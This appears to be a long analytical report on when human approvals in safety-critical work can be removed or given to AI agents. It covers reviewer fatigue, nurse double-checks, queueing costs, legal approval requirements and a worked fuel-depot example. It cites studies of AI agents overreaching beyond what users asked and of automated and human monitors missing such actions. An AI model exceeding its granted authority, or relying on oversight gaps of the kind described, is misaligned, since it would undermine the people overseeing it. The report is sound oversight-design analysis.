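People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven. An automated reviewer in the same study stopped slightly fewer, but the study was too small to show whether the difference is real.

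The two experiments differ in several ways, including the people and the kind of action. But more than a third of the requests in Yan's were bad, while Anthropic's had one bad request in a long run of good ones. Swain and Guttmann had noted the same pattern among factory inspectors, who found a smaller share of the defects when 1% or fewer of the items were defective. This is a problem for most safety approvals because dangerous requests are rare in a well-run plant, and the better people prepare their requests, the less practice the approver gets at finding a fault.

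*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending every action to a person for review can be less safe than sending fewer, because each request tires the reviewer and uses up some of their limited attention. For a rough calculation based on Anthropic's figures, suppose a reviewer sees 200 requests in a shift and catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% among the other 150. If the dangerous requests are spread evenly, the reviewer catches 8% of them overall. Now suppose a filter picks out 50 requests for review and lets the rest through. If the reviewer still catches 17% of the dangerous requests among those 50, the filter does better than full review when it picks out more than about 47% of all the dangerous requests. Choosing 50 at random would pick out 25%. The filter can therefore miss half of the dangerous requests and still leave the system as safe as before,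 with a quarter of the reviewing.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee more attention, though. A second group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for what the agent could do without asking. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, more than the people who saw every prompt. In most of those cases, the agent had asked and they had approved the action.

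How well an automated check works also depends on the mix of cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises AmPermBench, an outside test of an earlier version of auto mode with deliberately ambiguous instructions. The check missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 22 of 111 that were within it. The test was meant to be hard and the version is out of date, so these results don't show how auto mode performs now. But a check that stops 89% of clearly dangerous commands may stop far fewer when the danger depends on what the user meant, so a plant shouldn't assume that a miss rate measured on one kind of request applies to another.

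### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have decades of experience with second checks, which take time and may not catch any errors. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by stating the expected dose and asking the second nurse to agree.

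The most detailed evidence comes from *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), a study of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of one children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how the dose had been checked then compared what the patient had received with the medical record.

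The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 3,296 of them in the primed way and only 36, or 1%, independently. The rest had an incomplete check or none. A signature log would have shown excellent compliance despite the lack of independent checks. Across the 3,563 doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (odds ratio 0.89), but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher.

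This is weak evidence against independent checks, because 36 cases are far too few to test them, but it is fairly good evidence that a primed check adds little. In the formula, the second nurse's miss rate on the first nurse's errors may be close to 100%.

For another 1,577 doses, the hospital let nurses decide whether to double-check, and they did so for 416. Double-checked doses had 29% lower odds of an error, and the errors were potentially less serious. This may be because nurses who ask for a second opinion when they have a doubt want to know the answer. The nurses who double-checked may also have been more careful to begin with, or have had a quieter shift, and an observational study can't separate these explanations.

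Other research suggests the same but is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ten observational studies and three randomised ones, one of which was in a simulated setting. It rated three of the 13 as good quality. One of these linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy, a rate that ranged from 52% to 97% across all the studies. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

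*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* is a reply from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which advises on medication errors. It accepts that good studies are lacking but argues that hospitals should keep using independent double checks judiciously. NursingCenter's 2019 summary of the same review reports two good-quality studies in favour, while the review's abstract reports one. The summary mentions one study in which double checks were better at catching the wrong vial. The advantage wasn't significant for errors in doses based on the patient's weight, perhaps because a second person can see a wrong vial at a glance but has to redo the calculation to check such a dose.

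*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study that followed staff on children's wards, found that primed checks had developed as a way to get the two required signatures when people and time were short. One nurse asked why anyone should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. A hospital could probably improve the check by requiring it for fewer medicines and having the second nurse work out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer.

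Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes in Westbrook's hospital, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. Combining these figures gives about 124 hours of checking for each error avoided, but the estimate is shaky because they come from different hospitals. That much checking could be worthwhile for chemotherapy but not for paracetamol.

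### What waiting costs

A review that takes ten minutes can hold up a job for hours. If requests arrive at random, review times vary at random around their average and one reviewer takes the requests in order, queueing theory gives a simple formula for the average time from submitting a request to getting an answer:

average time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of requests a reviewer can handle in an hour of steady work. A reviewer who averages ten minutes per request has a service rate of 6 an hour.

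| Requests arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |

Raising the rate from 5 requests an hour to 5.5, or one extra every two hours, doubles the average time crews wait for an approval to two hours, although each request needs only ten minutes of the approver's attention. The approver is then busy 92% of the time. At 6 requests an hour the formula breaks down, because the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing.

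Some requests also take much longer than the average. On the same assumptions, if the average is one hour, about one request in twenty takes more than three. Real delays are often worse because requests bunch up at the start of a shift instead of arriving at random. If five approvers must sign in turn and each takes an hour on average, a request takes five hours on average.

Reviewers can shorten the queue by reading faster, which is tempting because a small time saving has a large effect. By the formula, at 5.5 arrivals an hour, a reviewer who spends about a minute and a half less on each request can handle 7 an hour instead of 6, which cuts the average time from two hours to 40 minutes. Plant staff will notice that permits come back sooner, but not what the reviewer has stopped reading. A long queue at an approval step can therefore raise that step's miss rate.

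One of HSE's remedies for busy times is to add a second reviewer who shares the queue. This cuts the average time from two hours to about 13 minutes but costs another salary or part of one.

Waiting for approval can also do harm directly. A patient may run out of medicine, or an accident may get worse during the delay. Software users also bypass approvals. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Approval can't catch anything in those sessions, so an estimate of its catch rate has to include the requests that never reach it.

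### A break-even test

An approval reduces harm overall if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes. Per request, that means:

fault rate × miss rate of the other checks × this step's catch rate on what they miss × harm per fault > average delay × harm per hour of delay + rate of wrongful refusal × harm per wrongful refusal

Comparing the risk an approval step removes with the risk it adds requires a common unit, such as money or expected injuries. Money is easier to follow, so suppose that a faulty request that goes ahead at the depot does £500,000 of harm on average. Most of these requests would do no harm, and a few would cause a fire. As before, 1% of requests are faulty and the supervisor misses 20% of those. The engineer's review is highly dependent on the supervisor's and catches 40% of the faulty requests the supervisor missed. It therefore prevents 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.4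 × £500,000, or £400 of harm per request.

The review also causes harm. Suppose each request waits two hours for the engineer, and each hour with an unreliable trip adds £100 of expected harm. The delay then adds £200 per request. If the engineer also wrongly refuses 2% of all requests, at £5,000 each in postponed repairs, that adds an average of £100 per request. The total is £300 per request, so the review is still worth keeping, but only by a small margin.

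These figures would all be uncertain in practice, so it helps to use the inequality to calculate what share of the faults missed by the supervisor the engineer must catch for the review to remove as much risk as it adds. With a two-hour wait, the engineer must catch 30%. If the wait falls to one hour, 20% is enough, and with a second engineer sharing the queue, about 12%. A depot that can't measure the catch rate precisely may still be able to tell whether it is nearer 10% or 50%.

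The calculation must use the rates that would hold after the change, because removing a reviewer can alter what the others do. A supervisor who knows that nobody will look at the form afterwards may read it more carefully. If that cuts the supervisor's miss rate from 20% to 12%, the depot lets through 12 faulty requests in 10,000 with one reviewer, the same number as with two. But technicians may take less care over requests that fewer people will read. If the fault rate rises to 1.5% and the supervisor is no more careful than before, 30 faulty requests in 10,000 get through.

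The harm per fault can matter more than every other factor in the calculation. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of the commands that the automated check had missed, and a reviewer with that catch rate would fail every version of the depot's test so far. But if a faulty request did £5 million of harm on average instead of £500,000, the break-even catch rate with a two-hour wait would fall from 30% to 3%, and even that reviewer would be worth the wait. This may be why Anthropic can replace most of its permission prompts and still tell users to check high-stakes production changes themselves.

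## Approvals that the law reserves for particular people

An airline could find that its second inspections catch almost nothing and still have to keep them, because US law requires them. No risk estimate makes a legally required approval optional, so checking the law first can save weeks of measuring catch rates. But the law sets only a minimum. A company may have added most of the signatures on its forms itself, and it can reconsider those.

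For each approval the law requires, an organisation needs to know who must give it, whether the approver must be human, whether someone else can do the work without taking on the responsibility, and what an AI agent may still prepare. US rules on tanks, chemical processes, aircraft, medicines and reactors differ considerably on these points, and other countries have their own rules.

### Entering a tank

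The air inside a tank can poison or suffocate workers who climb in to scrape out sludge. OSHA's rule on such confined spaces, 29 CFR 1910.146, requires a written permit before they go in. The permit must name an "entry supervisor", who has to sign it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018).

The supervisor checks that the permit records all the required tests, that the equipment is in place and that rescuers are available. They must also cancel the permit if a forbidden condition arises, and remove anyone who enters without authorisation. An AI agent can't be the supervisor, because OSHA defines the supervisor as a person, and the employer must train them and certify their training.

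The supervisor doesn't have to be senior. OSHA's examples include a foreman and a crew chief, and the supervisor may also be one of the two who climb in, if trained for both roles. Other people can test the air, as long as their names or initials appear beside the results. The supervisor's duties can also change hands during the job, for example at a shift change, and the new supervisor must then check that conditions still match the permit. So a plant that sends every entry permit to an area manager is doing more than OSHA requires. It could let a trained crew chief decide instead, though the permit would still need a signature.

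An employer can also legally avoid the full permit in two cases. In the first, bad air is the only hazard and the employer can show with measurements that constant ventilation is enough to keep the space safe. In the second, the air poses no hazard and the employer removes every other hazard without sending anyone in. Someone must still sign and date a certificate in both cases, and a long queue for signatures does not justify avoiding the full permit.

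### Changing a chemical process

The federal management-of-change rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), is much looser about who approves. Its text, reproduced in DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), requires plants to settle the authorisation of each change but gives no job title. Washington State's version, *Management of change* in the Washington Administrative Code, is nearly identical. The employer can therefore choose who authorises each kind of change, and could let a shift supervisor authorise a new type of gasket but send a new reaction to a committee.

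Those lines do not rule out software as the authoriser. But the employer must "establish and implement" its procedures, so if a plant's procedure requires the process safety engineer's signature, the plant must get it until it formally changes the procedure.

Removing the engineer may also count as a change that needs review. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from OSHA's head of enforcement to its regional administrators, covers how the rule applies when changes in organisation or staffing could affect a hazardous process. A plant that moves its engineer to another job and gives the approvals to an agent has changed its staffing as well as its paperwork, so it should expect an inspector to ask for the review.

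### Inspecting an aircraft repair

Some repairs could endanger an aircraft if done badly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* requires US airlines to list these jobs in their manuals as "required inspections". Another rule in the code, *Required inspection personnel* (14 CFR 121.371), restricts who may inspect them and sets conditions that software can't meet. Inspectors need the right certificate and training, and the airline must keep a list of their names, job titles and permitted inspections. Nobody may inspect their own work.

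The Code of Federal Regulations also protects inspectors from pressure. An airline has to separate required inspections from the rest of maintenance, so it can't merge the two teams to save a handoff. Only the inspection unit's supervisors, or the manager in charge of both functions, may overrule an inspector, so a maintenance manager can't do so because an aircraft is late.

An airline may hire another company to do its maintenance, including the required inspections, but the airline remains primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft.

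The law requires a second person, but that person may still make the same mistake as the first. A mechanic can tell the inspector how tight a bolt is before the inspector measures it, much as one nurse tells another the expected dose. The same subpart contains a stricter rule for twin-engine aircraft that fly far from any airport. Airlines must normally avoid working on two critical systems of the same kind, such as both engines, in one maintenance visit. If they can't avoid it, they must use two technicians, or have a second qualified person directly supervise one technician. Either way, a qualified person must then test the systems on the ground, and in flight if the airline's programme requires it, which can reveal a mistake that both people made.

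### Releasing a medicine

Under 21 CFR 211.22(a), US drug manufacturers must have a quality control unit with the responsibility and authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished products. The unit must also have the authority to review production records for errors. The FDA restated these requirements in a 2025 warning letter, *Private Label Skin Care Inc*.

That wording gives the decision to a unit and doesn't require its members to be human. The FDA gave its view in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a maker of homeopathic products in Michigan. The company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records meant to comply with FDA rules. Inspectors found that the company had never validated its manufacturing process, meaning it hadn't shown that the process reliably makes what it should. The company replied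 that it hadn't known about this requirement because the agent never mentioned it.

The company had stopped production by the time of the letter. The FDA wrote that if the company resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised human from the quality unit must review and clear anything an agent produces or recommends.

This was an extreme case, as the inspectors also found insects in the building and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter is addressed to one manufacturer and is not a new regulation. But the requirement for human clearance does not depend on those other violations, and other manufacturers would be unwise to assume that the FDA will treat them differently.

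Drug makers can still automate much of the work itself. *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority* (Drapeau, 2026), a trade-press article, cites another regulation, 21 CFR 211.68, which allows automated systems to perform manufacturing functions. Only authorised staff may change the master records, and the manufacturer must check the system's inputs and outputs for accuracy. How often it checks depends on how complex and reliable the system is.

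### Changing a nuclear plant

The approver can also be the regulator. A US reactor has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows why its design is safe. Under 10 CFR 50.59, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operating company may change the plant or procedures described in that report without asking the NRC, unless the change fails a test. It must ask if the change affects the technical specifications in its licence, or if the change would do any one of eight things:

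1. make an accident that the report covers more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. make a new type of accident possible
6. make a malfunction with a new result possible
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
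8. depart from a method of evaluation that the safety analysis relied on.

The company applies this test to its own plans. It must explain in a written evaluation why a change didn't need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, but the rule doesn't specify who must write the evaluation. If the evaluation is wrong, the company may make a change that needed the NRC's approval, and the NRC may learn of it only from the summary.

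Removing an approval step can require this test. The Code of Federal Regulations counts a removal from a procedure as a change if it affects how the plant performs or controls a safety function that its design relies on. This includes procedures containing the operator actions and response times that the safety analysis assumes. If the analysis assumes that an operator will confirm a valve's position within ten minutes, a plant can't give that job to an AI agent without first determining whether the NRC must approve the change.

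This text is current as of July 2026 and may change. Power Magazine describes a broad NRC proposal to update the controls on changes to a plant's licensing basis, which is the set of commitments and analyses that support its licence.

### Using AI to decide whether to ask the regulator

Since the rule doesn't specify who must write the evaluation, a plant might have software do it. *Automating 50.59s with AI*, which Fox presented at a 2025 workshop, describes one attempt. Fox runs Nuclearn, which sells AI to nuclear plants.

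Staff first determine whether 50.59 applies to the change or another regulation governs it. They then screen the change to see whether it could harm a function described in the safety analysis. If it could, they evaluate it against the eight criteria. By Fox's rough count, there are about ten screenings and a hundred decisions about whether 50.59 applies for every full evaluation.

| Stage | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for AI | Fox's verdict on using AI |
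|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule apply? | Easy | Moderate | Achievable, ready to use |
| Screening | Moderate | Easier | Achievable, ready to use |
| Full evaluation | Difficult | Difficult | Possible, but hard to make as rigorous as an engineer's work |

The first stage is easy for engineers partly because they already know the other regulations, but Nuclearn had to split it into more than 20 steps and over 80 calls to a language model. Asking a good general model directly didn't work. When Fox asked Claude Opus 4.1 to screen a report about a missed turbine-valve test, it produced four screening questions instead of the two in the industry's guide. A full evaluation may also need engineering calculations and knowledge that experienced staff have never written down. Fox thought AI would definitely speed up the research for an evaluation, but answered "maybe" on whether its technical rigour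 was satisfactory.

Fox gave no accuracy figures and has an interest in selling the product. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so the verdict on full evaluations may now be too pessimistic. The verdict on screening isn't safe to rely on either, because screening errors can be hard to notice. Suppose a plant screens 100 changes a year, and 10 need a full evaluation. If the software wrongly clears one of those 10, an engineer who reads only the changes it flags for full evaluation will never see that one, and nobody will evaluate it.

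Nuclearn's design includes an agent meant to challenge the analysis. This may help, but Drapeau warns that a second agent using the same model or the same data can miss the same problems.

### What an agent may prepare

Even where the law requires a person's decision, an agent can do much of the work that leads up to it.

| Approval | What must stay | What an agent could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to a confined space | The named supervisor's checks and signature | A draft permit; a comparison of gas readings with the limits, such as 19.5% to 23.5% for oxygen |
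| Change to a chemical process | Authorisation under the employer's own procedure | A draft of the technical basis; a list of the procedures and training that the change affects |
| Required aircraft inspection | Inspection by a listed person who didn't do the work | A list of eligible inspectors on the shift; a list of inspections still open |
| Release of a medicine | Approval or rejection by the quality unit | A comparison of the batch record with the specification |
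| Change to a reactor | NRC approval if the change fails the test | A search of the safety analysis; a draft screening |

Preparing a decision can largely determine it, though. In Drapeau's example, an agent searches ten years of records about manufacturing problems and gives the reviewer the five it considers relevant. The reviewer may assess those five well and never learn that the agent left out a sixth, which mattered most. A reviewer who can search the same records, and sometimes does, has a better chance of finding the sixth. Those searches take time, so a company that wants real approvals shouldn't expect the agent to save all of the reviewer's reading time.

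### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so an agent that approves valve changes on a gas network might come under this rule. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

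It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Whoever uses the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate checks should make each person's judgment less dependent on the other's. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

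Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and a year later to AI in products that EU safety law already covered. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. EU lawmakers took up amendments in 2026, so an organisation should take the wording and dates from the current consolidated text.

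### When a rule doesn't mention AI

Most of the US rules date from before anyone could delegate a decision to an AI agent. One reading is that they allow whatever they don't forbid. The other is that they lack protections an agent would need, because their drafters assumed a person would do the work.

In 2023 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, began examining this question in a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe ways of meeting the regulations that it accepts. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, did the analysis and found potential gaps in 71 guides, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Some guides implied that operators or technicians would act by hand. The largest group concerned periodic testing and monitoring that people were expected to do. The guides on radiation safety implied that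 only certified professionals could carry out certain tasks, which reflected the NRC's own requirements.

The same review also supports the permissive reading. It found that most regulatory requirements specify that an action must be completed but don't give humans a particular role. The NRC concluded that its framework is "generally sufficient" for AI, though more guidance would help in some areas. On this view, a plant that uses an agent to draft a 50.59 evaluation has the same duty to get it right as one that uses an engineer.

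However, duties written for people come with conditions that make the approval useful. OSHA requires training for the person who signs a confined-space permit, and airline inspectors need certificates and may not check their own work. The rule on chemical process changes sets no such conditions for the authoriser, so a plant could put an agent in that role without breaking any stated requirement for competence or independence. The review of the nuclear guides raised a similar concern about testing. Nuclear Engineering International reports that guidance may need to cover the quality of training data, abnormal outputs, and ways to stop errors from spreading.

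The permissive reading of many of these texts is probably correct, but it is a poor basis for removing an approval. A regulator may interpret the text differently once something has gone wrong, and the Michigan company had no warning that mentioned AI agents before the FDA's letter. A cautious organisation would first ask the regulator for a written view. Until it has one, it can have the agent prepare the case and keep a named person who is able to refuse the request.

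An organisation needs an exception or a change in the law to remove an approval that the law clearly requires. Existing exceptions include emergency departures from a reactor licence, standing orders that let hospital staff give certain treatments without a new order from a doctor, and Utah's waiver of some prescribing rules for an AI system.

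## Tests for deciding which approvals must stay

After setting aside the approvals that the law reserves for particular people, an organisation may still have dozens of others to decide about. Two existing tests can help. Mining companies use one to identify the few precautions on which lives depend, and chemical companies use the other to decide which safeguards may count in a risk calculation. Neither test was designed for approvals, and most approvals do badly on both. Some of those should be removed, but others are worth fixing.

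### The critical-control test from mining

The mining test comes from the *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2015) by the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an association of large mining companies. A company first lists its "material unwanted events", which are accidents, such as an underground fire, whose consequences exceed a threshold the company has set. ICMM recommends basing the threshold on the worst foreseeable loss, not likelihood, because people may misjudge how likely a rare disaster is. For example, lightning rarely ignites methane underground, but the result could be disastrous. At the fuel depot, petrol overflowing from the tank would count even if it had never happened there.

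The company then lists its controls. ICMM defines a control as an act, object or system that prevents the accident or limits its consequences, and whose performance the company can specify, observe, measure and audit. Procedures, rules, training, supervision and management plans don't meet this definition because they support or describe controls and don't stop an accident themselves, though ICMM considers them important. The depot's approval procedure is therefore not a control. The process safety engineer's review might be one, if the depot can state which faults the engineer should catch and check how often the engineer catches them.

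A control is critical if its absence or failure would significantly increase the risk despite the other controls. To decide this, a company considers whether the control has a backup and whether it works against several causes or consequences. A decision tree from the mining company BHP Billiton also covers whether the control is independent. The list of critical controls should be short, and each one gets an owner, a performance standard and a trigger for action. In ICMM's example, a sealed cab protects a driver from diesel fumes, and the trigger is reached when 5% of inspections and tests find ventilation problems that nobody fixes before the truck goes back to work. For a signature, the depot would need a comparable figure, such as the share of faulty requests that the engineer misses.

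ICMM's guide also includes a method, credited to the mining companies BHP Billiton and MMG, that ranks controls from level 1 to level 6. Controls that rely on people's skill and judgement reach level 3 at most, which is rated inadequate for the most severe accidents. The same act can reach level 5, which is adequate, if it is part of a management system with a written procedure, fixed limits of authority, periodic assessment of trained staff, verified results and strict control of changes. Automatic devices range from level 4 to level 6. An approval based on an engineer's experience is therefore level 3 at best, even if the engineer is excellent, and the depot would have to build such a system around the engineer to reach a higher level.

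ICMM published a new edition of its critical control management guide in April 2026. According to *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* (Nkomfe, 2026), the new edition merges two older guides and strengthens the criteria for identifying, implementing and verifying critical controls.

### Safeguards that count in a risk calculation

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s as a quick way to estimate risk, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). An analyst estimates how often something starts an accident and how often each safeguard would fail to stop it, roughly to the nearest factor of ten, then multiplies the figures. The calculation may include only "independent protection layers", which are devices, systems or actions that can each stop the accident regardless of what started it and what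 the other layers do.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the depot disables a trip ten times a year, and that one time in 1,000 this would cause an overflow if nothing else intervened. That is one overflow in 100 years. A protection layer that fails one time in ten would reduce this to one in 1,000 years. A safeguard that doesn't qualify as a protection layer gets no credit, so the estimate stays at one in 100 years. This test is stricter than the break-even arithmetic, which credited the engineer's review with whatever share of faults it caught.

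*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) gives the criteria for a layer. The Process Safety Leadership Group, which brought together the British fuel industry and its regulators, wrote it after the Buncefield disaster of 2005, in which petrol overflowed from a depot tank and exploded.

An effective protection layer must detect the developing danger, determine what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm is only part of a layer, because someone must also respond to it and have a way to stop the flow. Even a complete layer that relies on an operator responding to an ordinary alarm is credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most.

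A layer is independent only if it shares no sensor, valve or person with another layer or with whatever started the accident. The group's most cautious assumption is that an operator whose mistake starts an overflow can't be relied on to respond correctly to the alarm that follows.

To be auditable, a layer needs tests and records showing that it still works. The group wants people to take practical tests comparable to the functional tests that technicians run on hardware.

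The answers depend on which accident is being considered. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, notes that the same safeguard may qualify for one scenario but not another, and that mistakes about this are common. For example, the shift supervisor's signature may protect against a clash between two crews' jobs, but not against a clash with a job the supervisor requested.

### Why a signature usually fails, and how to repair it

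Because of its timing alone, an approval is almost never a protection layer. An engineer who signs at 09:00 can't detect petrol rising in the tank at 11:00, or close a valve to stop it. The Process Safety Leadership Group does allow a second person's check to count as making the initial mistake rarer, but only if the check is a formal requirement of the procedure and is independent, effective and recorded. Informal checks get no real credit even where they help, partly because people can let them lapse without anyone reviewing the change.

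The hard part is ensuring that the checker is independent. The group advises asking why the checker would spot an error that the first person missed. In its example, a worker has to open a valve and a colleague checks. If the worker forgets the task, nobody may call the colleague. If the worker opens the wrong valve and points it out, the colleague will confirm that it is open, even though it is the wrong one. If the valve is only partly open, the colleague may see exactly what the worker saw. A second signature at the depot can fail in the same ways.

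| Mistake | Why a second signature may miss it | What would give the signer a chance |
|---|---|---|
| A technician disconnects the trip without a request | The signer never hears about it | A daily comparison of disabled trips with approved requests |
| The request names the wrong tank | The signer reviews the tank named on the form | Finding the tank with false alarms in the alarm log before reading the form |
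| The inlet valve is shut but leaks | The form says "shut", and so does the control panel | The result of a recent leak test |

In each case, the repair gives the signer a source of information that doesn't pass through the requester, which a third signature wouldn't do. The group advises analysts not to claim a benefit from a check unless they can justify it in writing.

Signatures are also hard to audit because the record shows only that someone signed. Other controls that depend on people have the same problem. The conference paper *Independent protective layers and human response using human factors principles verification* notes that it can be difficult to set accurate criteria for verifying them. One way to test an approval is to occasionally put a deliberate error that poses no real hazard into a request and record whether the approver stops it.

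A signature that doesn't meet these criteria may still provide useful information, but the depot shouldn't rely on it to prevent an overflow until someone has fixed the approval step.

### Reversibility, speed and spread

Guidance on AI agents adds questions that the older tests only partly cover. Under the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, organisations keep a register of an agent's "consequential events". The register records why each event matters, whether it can be reversed, what check it needs, who approves it and where to escalate it. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions into three tiers. An agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, keeps an operator informed about medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before taking high-risk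 or irreversible ones.

At a depot, a decision should count as reversible only if someone would notice a mistake and correct it before it did harm. Disabling a trip can fail this test even though anyone can switch it back on in seconds, because an explosion could happen first. In one of the Process Safety Leadership Group's worked examples, a tank fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, 400 cubic metres of spare room lasts 20 minutes. If an operator checks the tank once an hour, a wrong decision to start filling it is irreversible in practice. Someone, possibly new to the site, also has to work out what is wrong and reach the valve within those 20 minutes.

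A flawed agent could also spread a mistake further than a careless manager would, by approving every similar request at every depot that uses it. The World Economic Forum warns that a single weakness in a model shared by many agents can affect all of them at once. A wrong limit in a fixed rule can spread too if someone copies it from site to site, but an engineer can read the rule and find the error.

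As with cross-checking, it also matters what the approver knows. If the approver knows something the requester doesn't, the organisation can consider whether the requester could get that knowledge without an approval. For example, the technician's screen could show the control-room operator's delivery schedule before the technician writes the request. An engineer's understanding of how a valve fails is much harder to share this way.

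Official guidance differs on whether a person must approve the serious cases. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority calls for human approval at important checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour by the agent. The World Economic Forum accepts that fixed software rules can take over some checkpoints when there are too many for people to review properly, but it adds that no critical boundary should depend only on one AI system overseeing another. The Forum's position fits the depot better, because a locked valve is more reliable than a tired manager. Singapore's approach makes more sense for cases nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

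Many developers favour relaxing approvals as an agent builds a good record. That is reasonable for frequent, visible errors. For rare errors, ICMM's warning applies: the absence of accidents is no evidence that controls are working. An agent could correctly approve 500 sound requests and still approve the first dangerous one.

### The tests in order

These questions fit into a short procedure for approvals that the law neither requires nor rules out. The procedure covers each function of a signature separately, because the functions may need different treatment.

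1. Describe the worst that could foreseeably happen if nobody performed the function. If nothing would happen, or if a control that passes the tests above already performs it, delete it.
2. If a fixed condition can perform the function, and a sensor or record supplies the facts reliably, replace it with a rule or an interlock.
3. If losing the function would noticeably raise the chance or severity of a serious accident, even with the other controls working, skip to step 5.
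4. Give the function to an agent if the records contain what the decision needs, a mistake would stay within one job, and someone would notice and correct it before it did harm.
5. If someone on shift other than the requester has the information and competence to decide, give it to them.
6. Otherwise, keep the approval where it is.

Rules come before people and agents because they behave the same way every time, and because ICMM ranks automatic devices above judgement for severe accidents. The third step, which keeps agents from deciding alone on material safety controls, is the most debatable part of the procedure. In Anthropic's experiment, software stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and something similar may be true of some plant approvals. An organisation that suspects this can have the agent check requests alongside the approver. It can also add an interlock that makes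 the worst outcome impossible. The decision may then no longer be critical, and an agent could make it.

An approval that reaches the last step may still fail the break-even test because people wait too long for it. For a critical approval, it is better to shorten the wait, for example by adding a second engineer, or to give the approver better information.

### The five signatures at the depot

At the fictional depot, the procedure gives these outcomes for the request to disable the high-level trip from 10:00 to 14:00 while the inlet valve is shut.

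| Signature | Would losing its function make an overflow noticeably more likely? | What decides the outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance supervisor | No, as long as the valve is locked | Mistakes show up the same day and cost only time | Give to an agent |
| Control-room operator | Yes | A lock can hold the inlet valve shut | Replace with an interlock |
| Shift supervisor | Yes | Knows what is happening on site and didn't make the request | Give to on-shift staff |
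| Process safety engineer | Yes | Can judge whether the shut valve really isolates the tank | Keep |
| Operations manager | No, if someone else can postpone deliveries | The other signers have already checked what is on the form | Delete |

A trapped-key interlock can prevent deliveries more reliably than the control-room operator's signature. The key that disables the trip comes free only when someone has locked the inlet valve shut, and the valve stays locked until the key goes back. The interlock must not depend on the level switch, which is under repair. It also can't alert the operator that the trip is off, so the depot needs an automatic message that the operator has to acknowledge. After the repair, the operator should still test the trip before petrol flows, because the key can be returned even if the new switch doesn't work.

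With the valve locked, the maintenance supervisor's check carries much less risk, and an agent can find most of what it needs in the maintenance records. If the agent underestimates how long the repair will take, everyone knows by 14:00 and a delivery may have to wait. An agent that made the same mistake at every depot would cause many late deliveries but no overflow.

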